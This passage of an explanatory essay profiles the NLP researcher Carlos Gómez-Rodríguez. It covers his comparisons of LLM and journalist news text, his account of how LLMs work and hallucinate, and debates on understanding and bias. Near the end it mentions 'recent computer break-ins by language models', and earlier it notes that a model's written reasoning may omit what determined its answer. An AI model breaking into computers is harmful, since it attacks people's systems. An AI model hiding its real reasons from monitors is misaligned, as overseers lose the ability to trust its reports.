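Most of these differences are small, but in nearly every row the six models are either all above the human figure or all below it. The models also resemble each other more than any of them resembles the journalists.

The grammatical rows required a program to analyse each sentence, not just count words. For example, "has" is an auxiliary in "Peter has eaten an apple" and a main verb in "Peter has an apple". The researchers ran all the text through Stanza, which labels word classes and builds both dependency and constituency trees, and then compared the counts.

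Parsing also made a subtler measurement possible, with a score that Gómez-Rodríguez and Ferrer-i-Cancho had introduced in their 2022 work on the distance between words and their heads:

Ω = (random total − actual total) / (random total − smallest possible total)

Each total is the sum of the distances in one sentence. "Peter ate an apple" has a total of four, and the smallest possible total for it is three. Random orderings of its four words have an average total of five, so Ω is (5 − 4) / (5 − 3), or 0.5. An order with the smallest possible total scores 1, and random orders score 0 on average.

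The human sentences had clearly higher Ω values than any model's, and the six models' values were almost identical. Yet the journalists' links were slightly longer in absolute terms than those of every model except Falcon. In sentences of 21 to 30 words, they averaged 3.64 positions, against about 3.5. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues explain that the journalists used sentence structures that need longer links, but ordered the words within them more efficiently.

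The published study did not depend on his fast parsers, although CITIC links it to them. Stanza could process the study's roughly 240,000 sentences in under an hour and a half at the speed it reached in the SALSA tests.

The team labelled emotions using a separate, unmodified language model, so the labels are only as accurate as that model. The evidence for the abstract's claim that toxicity rises with model size is weak. Between the smallest and largest LLaMA, the share of texts labelled as disgusted rose from 7.2% to 8.3%, while fear and anger rose less and unevenly. A news story can also be frightening without being toxic, so the fear label is not a measure of toxicity.

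All four LLaMA models had a higher ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns than the journalists did. Mistral's ratio was very slightly higher than the journalists', and Falcon's was lower. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues describe this as a sexist bias that most of the models magnify, but they also offer a more innocent explanation. The models used more pronouns overall, and if some of the extra ones were a generic "he", the ratio would rise even if the models mentioned no more men.

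The comparison is also somewhat unfair. The journalists knew the whole story when they wrote their opening paragraphs, while the models had only a headline. The sampling settings favoured likely words, which by itself makes text more uniform. Most importantly, the researchers tested only base models, which lack the later tuning that turns an LLM into an assistant. They left out tuned models to isolate the effects of size and training text, so their results don't describe the chatbots most people use.

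### A second look through a formal grammar

In March 2025 Gómez-Rodríguez presented initial results from CITIC's comparison of human and LLM text at the Kyoto University workshop. CITIC's account of the talk gives no figures but lists his proposals for further work: more languages, customised models and the influence of gender. The first two would address limits of the news study, which covered only English text and general-purpose models.

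Three months later, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), with Gómez-Rodríguez as the last of four authors, reanalyzed the same news texts in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. They used the English Resource Grammar, an explicit, hand-built grammar of the sort that his fast parsers do without. It follows Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a linguistic theory precise enough to run as a program, and distinguishes 298 kinds of construction. For example, it can identify that "law" takes a clause in "There is a law that…", a use that appeared only in the human texts.

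The human texts used a wider range of constructions, and used them more evenly, than any of the models' texts. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists used 1,736 participial clauses (such as "having tried that"), against an average of 1,116 for the models, though part of this difference may come from the human sentences being longer. The models' texts contained more questions, 428 against 268, and strung more clauses together. The journalists used about twice as many different dictionary entries as any single model, but five of the six models spread their words more evenly over the grammar's fine-grained word classes.

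Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared twelve journalists and found that two journalists typically differed more from each other than a journalist differed from an LLM. The researchers suggest that an LLM writes like an average of many people, which would explain why its writing is fairly similar to each journalist's. Subject matter could also explain some of the result, because reporters tend to specialise, whereas the models were given headlines from every part of the newspaper.

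Because this study uses the same texts, it confirms that the earlier differences don't depend on one style of grammatical analysis, but it can't show that they hold for other texts or models. Many of the differences in individual constructions are also tentative. With only nine collections of text to compare, no difference in the common constructions stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

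The finding on vocabulary has better support from other studies. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite work on college application essays in which people used a greater variety of verbs than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a comparison of conversations in which people varied their words more than ChatGPT. The difference therefore also appears in tuned models and outside news. The finding on participial constructions is less certain, because a 2024 study by Tony Berber Sardinha found the reverse, with more of them in AI text. All of these models are now several generations old, and it is not yet known whether the best LLMs of 2026 still have a narrower vocabulary than journalists or order their words less economically.

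Gómez-Rodríguez has meanwhile kept working on grammar. In *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (April 2026), he and Alemany-Puig survey attempts to define which dependency trees human languages allow. The best-known rule, projectivity, in effect forbids links that cross when drawn above the sentence. "Peter ate an apple yesterday that was sour" breaks it, because the link from "ate" to "yesterday" crosses the one from "apple" to "sour". The rule makes parsers simpler and faster, and it works well enough for English, where crossings are rare. But in one treebank of Ancient Greek that includes poetry, almost three quarters of the sentences break it. The two researchers suspect that some theories that allow no crossings reflect their designers' taste for tidy trees more than the facts of the language. They find that none of the looser rules suits every language either, so parsers will have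 to differ from one language to another.

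## What he says in public about language models

Gómez-Rodríguez also explains LLMs to people outside his field. According to CITIC's *Does AI Understand Us or Just Pretend To?* (2024), he was to give a lecture, "What's Behind the ChatGPT Revolution?", on 5 June 2024 at the A Coruña headquarters of the foundation Afundación. The lecture was to cover how models like ChatGPT work and whether they understand language or only appear to. It was part of a charity evening for a local food bank, with a panel of technology executives and two comedians.

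Gómez-Rodríguez wrote the chapter *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (February 2025) for Funcas, a research foundation of the Spanish savings banks. In it he answered the first question in detail and left the second open. He left out the internal components of an LLM because readers don't need them to follow the debate and because a different design may replace today's within a few years.

He divides the history of NLP into three stages. Until the late 1980s, experts wrote rules by hand, which was expensive, and the rules never covered all the exceptions. Programs then learned from examples, but each did only one job, so a Spanish-to-English translation program couldn't summarise. His own fast parsers belong to this stage, since they can only parse. The third stage began with LLMs. A single LLM learns from ordinary text and can do many jobs that nobody trained it for separately.

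### From word counts to answers

His explanation starts with the Markov chain, a type of model that the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov described in 1906. It estimates what comes next from the last few items in a sequence. To build one for language, Gómez-Rodríguez counts words in a million-word collection of Spanish text. The phrase "unidos de", as in *Estados Unidos de América*, occurs 13 times. The next word is "Norteamérica" 7 times, "América" 5 times and "trabajar" (to work) once, so the estimated probabilities are 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. To generate text, a program draws the next word at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats with the new last two words.

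He shows the results of this procedure on a Spanish Bible, with different amounts of context. When the program used one word of context, its output had biblical vocabulary but made no sense and contained grammatical errors. With three words, the grammar was nearly right, but the passage still meant nothing. With ten, the text was coherent because the program had copied a passage word for word. A sequence of ten words hardly ever occurs twice, so the table contains only one way to continue. More text wouldn't solve this, because most ten-word sequences in any new piece of writing have never appeared before.

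Neural networks avoid the problem because they can learn from sequences that are similar but not identical. They represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. If the training text contains "lost control of the plane", a network can use it to continue "lost control of the aeroplane", while a table of word counts treats the two phrases as unrelated. He also credits the Transformer, a 2017 network design that relates every word in a text directly to every other, and the huge amount of text on the internet. Llama 3 learned from some 7 to 10 trillion words; by one estimate, all the world's books contain about 16 trillion.

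He uses the Tower of Hercules, a Roman lighthouse in A Coruña, to show what size adds to a language model. He had a Spanish version of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, continue the words "La torre de Hércules es". It produced three fluent texts, which placed the tower in Alicante, Palma de Mallorca and Catalonia. BLOOM, a larger model trained on about 200 billion words, placed it in A Coruña all three times. Most of its other details were also right, though one text wrongly put the tower on an islet.

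Nobody had trained BLOOM to tell the truth, and Gómez-Rodríguez attributes the improvement to scale alone. He says that it surprised researchers in the field. Three samples from each model can only illustrate this, but the general point is well established. Part of the reason is that most texts that mention the tower's location give the right city, so a model that predicts those texts well will usually name it too.

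BLOOM was less dependable when he gave it a question. Two of its three continuations of "What is the Tower of Hercules?" were answers, and the third was a string of further questions about the tower's height and location. All three are plausible, since an exam paper may contain one question after another. Developers make answers more likely through instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's own responses and the developers adjust it to produce more of the kind that people prefer.

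### Hallucination and what tuning adds

A hallucination is LLM output that sounds plausible but is false or makes no sense. Gómez-Rodríguez argues that it is not a malfunction, because developers train models to produce plausible text, and a fluent paragraph about a tower in Alicante is plausible text. He cites Hicks and colleagues, who compare hallucination to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He suggests that the human equivalent is someone who won't admit to knowing nothing about a subject and says whatever will get them through the conversation.

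He says tuning that rewards true answers can reduce hallucination. A model can also look up documents before it responds, so that it less often has to answer without the information it needs. He thinks both methods help but neither guarantees an end to the problem, and he cites two papers that call hallucination inevitable or permanent. He advises people never to presume that an LLM's statement is true, and to check it elsewhere if it matters.

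The advice is sound, but the argument that errors are inevitable is weaker than it looks. A proof that every LLM must be wrong about something doesn't show how often it will be wrong about the questions people ask. His explanation that models learn what is plausible also fits an untuned model best. Once developers reward truth, as he acknowledges they can, the model no longer learns only what is plausible. How often it invents things then depends partly on whether its training rewards saying "I don't know" over guessing confidently.

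His stronger claim is that tuning makes a model's abilities more consistent but never adds any. His evidence is that BLOOM could answer questions without tuning. This supports the claim for one simple ability, and it helps correct the idea that human raters teach a chatbot what it knows.

Gómez-Rodríguez's description of ChatGPT and Claude as text predictors tuned to human preferences is a poor guide to the later stages of training today, because it leaves out reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. In this training, the model makes many attempts, and the kinds of reasoning that succeed become more likely. Researchers disagree about how far this creates new skills and how far it makes a model use its existing skills more reliably, but the practical gains are large.

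He wrote that the best LLMs were highly reliable unless a request involved complex reasoning, very specialised knowledge, current news or a weak point such as arithmetic. He explained that LLMs struggle with arithmetic because they receive text in chunks and have no direct access to the digits of a number, and he compared this to a blind person answering questions about colours. By late 2026 the best LLMs were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so complex reasoning and specialised knowledge no longer belong among the exceptions as he stated them.

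Some of those proofs are written so that software can check each step, which provides the external verification he recommends. This works because a formal proof is either valid or not, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is what mathematicians meant. No program can check a biography or a news summary this way, so his warning applies more strongly to them.

His view on bias has held up better. He says that models learn sexism and racism from unfiltered internet text and that tuning can reduce them. Agencia SINC's *Los nuevos modelos de IA todavía reproducen estereotipos raciales y de género* reports on a study in which two reasoning models often reproduced racial and gender stereotypes when asked to describe fictional patients with common illnesses. Better reasoning did not by itself make the models fairer, which is what we would expect if the stereotypes come from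 the training text.

### Whether machine prose has to be dull

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in the *New Yorker* that an LLM averages the choices of other writers, and that the average is as uninteresting as possible. Gómez-Rodríguez calls this a misleading simplification. An LLM draws words from a distribution, as the Markov chain does, rather than averaging them or always choosing the most likely one, so an unusual word can always come up.

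Users can also make unusual words more likely by raising a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. After "unidos de", a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "Norteamérica" from 0.54 to 0.45, leaves "América" at 0.38 and raises "trabajar" from 0.08 to 0.17.

He adds that human judges have sometimes preferred LLM stories to human ones, and refers to his own contest with Williams. He admits that results vary with length, genre, language and the quality of the human competitors, but concludes that there is no theoretical or empirical argument that LLM text has to be dull.

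He is right that nothing in the method requires it. But rare words are not necessarily interesting choices, and a high temperature can produce nonsense as easily as originality. He also says little in his reply about tuning, which shifts the probabilities towards what raters like. A tuned model's writing could therefore be more predictable than its training text, even though the model still draws words at random.

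There is good evidence that LLMs make writing more uniform. Agencia SINC's *Las herramientas de IA para generar texto homogenizan el lenguaje* (2026) describes a study in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, from Reddit stories to political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. The rewriting mostly preserved the meaning but cut the variation in complexity between texts by 21% to 50%. Programs that infer authors' personal characteristics from their style were, on average, six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts. In a press release on the study, Nature Asia says the likely mechanism is a preference for common patterns of language.

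This means Chiang had a point about the typical output of LLMs, even if he was wrong about how they produce it. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues also found, when they compared news texts, that those by the six models resembled one another more than they resembled those by journalists. Neither result refutes Gómez-Rodríguez, because a text can be good and still resemble many others. The models in both studies are old, and Sourati's team measured rewriting, which gives a model less freedom than writing a story from scratch.

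### Opaque models and important decisions

Gómez-Rodríguez says that nobody knows why or how larger models acquire abilities such as answering questions. He calls these abilities emergent, meaning they appear at a certain scale without anyone having designed them. Researchers disagree about how suddenly they appear, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make gradual progress look like a jump.

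He argues that an LLM may inform a person who makes an important decision but should not make the decision itself, because nobody can explain why it gives one answer and not another. He also cites bias and hallucination as reasons. In his conclusion, he states this as a rule without exceptions.

Researchers have made some progress on the problem since he wrote. They can trace parts of the computation inside a model, and many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another program can monitor it. But the tracing covers only fragments of what a large model does, and the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. His premise still broadly holds, but his rule doesn't automatically follow from it. Doctors can't fully explain their judgements either, and patients rely on them partly because they have a record and can be held responsible. For an LLM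 with a good record at a narrow task, the question of responsibility may be a better reason for caution than opacity.

He has also warned that the cost of the best models is creating an oligopoly of large technology companies, and that smaller models, some of them open source, had not yet caught up. By late 2026, the best downloadable models were some months behind the leading ones. Users now depend less on the oligopoly because they have good alternatives for most purposes, but training a leading model still takes more money than a university has.

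### The debate on understanding

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues call LLMs "stochastic parrots". On this view, an LLM repeats patterns from its training text and chooses words by chance, without understanding what they mean. Gómez-Rodríguez retells a thought experiment in which Bender compares an LLM that learns only from text to a person who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, locked in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, the person might learn which strings of symbols follow which and produce convincing replies. But the person would never learn what the words mean, because nothing in the library links the symbols to objects or experiences.

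Against this, he describes a puzzle he gave ChatGPT with GPT-4. Someone puts an ice cube in a glass of water, puts the glass in a black box and carries the box to the living room. There they take out the glass, pour its contents on the floor, return the glass to the box and take the box to the kitchen. The model answered that the ice cube was on the living-room floor and would probably have melted in twenty minutes. A person would solve this by picturing the scene and updating it at each step. He thinks high reliability on such questions is hard to explain without some understanding of the world, but accepts that shallow pattern matching might account for it.

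He therefore gives more weight to an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023) with Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid. The researchers trained a GPT-2-type model from scratch only on lists of moves such as "C3" and "D4", without giving it any human language, a board or the rules. After training, it suggested legal moves more than 99% of the time.

A model might manage that by memorising patterns in the lists, so the researchers also looked inside it and found an internal map of the board's 64 squares. When they altered the map, the model's play changed, which showed that it was using the map to choose its moves. Gómez-Rodríguez's explanation is that the best way to predict the next move is to understand the game, and he suggests that the best way to predict the next word may likewise be to understand the world the text describes.

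The experiment is a good answer to the claim that predicting strings can produce only surface patterns, but a weaker answer to the Thai library. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the state of the board, so the text contains everything the model needs. Thai books leave out a great deal about what rice tastes like or what blue looks like, and Bender's argument is about that missing connection to the world. Someone who thinks meaning requires such a connection can accept the Othello result and still say that the model doesn't know what a disc is. But if understanding means having and using an accurate internal model, the result is a small case of understanding.

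Gómez-Rodríguez acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what it means to understand language, and that Othello is far simpler than human language. He concludes that neither side has conclusive evidence. Still, he seems to lean towards the view that LLMs have some understanding, since he calls the experiment solid evidence of modelling in a toy setting and says that LLMs appear able to infer meanings from text.

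He also takes a middle position on the words people use for LLMs. He considers it a mistake to credit an LLM with empathy or emotions, or to accuse it of lying. But he questions whether people should always refuse to use verbs such as "reason" for something that isn't human or conscious, when its results are often indistinguishable from a person's. On consciousness, he cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that the LLMs of the time were probably not conscious but that people should take the possibility seriously for their successors.

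SMC España, a Spanish science media centre that helps journalists find expert sources, takes a firmer position in *El artículo que ChatGPT no quiere que leas* (November 2026). It tells journalists that it is incorrect to suggest that language models think, understand or lie. It quotes Ramón López de Mántaras, a founder of Spain's main public AI institute, who says that human terms make the technology seem greater to investors, customers and the public. That is a fair reason for journalists to be careful, but a description can help a company's sales and still be accurate. Gómez-Rodríguez judges each verb separately, which is more defensible than banning them all, because lying requires an intention to deceive and solving the ice-cube puzzle does not.

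### Science, small languages and policy

Gómez-Rodríguez limits the chapter to what follows from how LLMs work. He names several other problems without discussing them in detail: training on copyrighted text without permission, false information and manipulation, academic fraud, large-scale replacement of jobs, the carbon footprint of computing, and oligopoly.

Montoliu (2026) wrote in *Ciencia con IA* in September that AI systems now carry out more than half of all reviews of scientific papers. He considers them excellent at judging work that resembles earlier work but prone to reject new ideas. If accepting a paper counts as an important decision, Gómez-Rodríguez's rule on decisions would allow an LLM to help a reviewer but not to replace one. His advice on hallucination also implies that researchers should look up every reference an LLM gives them.

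His contributions to smaller languages have been practical. They include the Galician model Bertinho and a 2016 paper on creating a Galician treebank from existing resources for closely related languages, which appears in the University of Santiago de Compostela's list *Publicacións nas que colabora con Carlos Gómez Rodríguez*. Galician has few annotated texts, so reusing these resources saves much of the work of starting from nothing.

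He takes no position in the chapter on AI regulation or the risk of catastrophe. Other Spanish specialists have taken strong positions. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, three AI experts call talk of superintelligence and human extinction a smokescreen for real and immediate problems. They want the law to hold developers directly responsible for the recent computer break-ins by language models, which they describe as cybercrimes. His warnings about hallucination and opacity are compatible with their view, but also with the view that more capable models could become dangerous.
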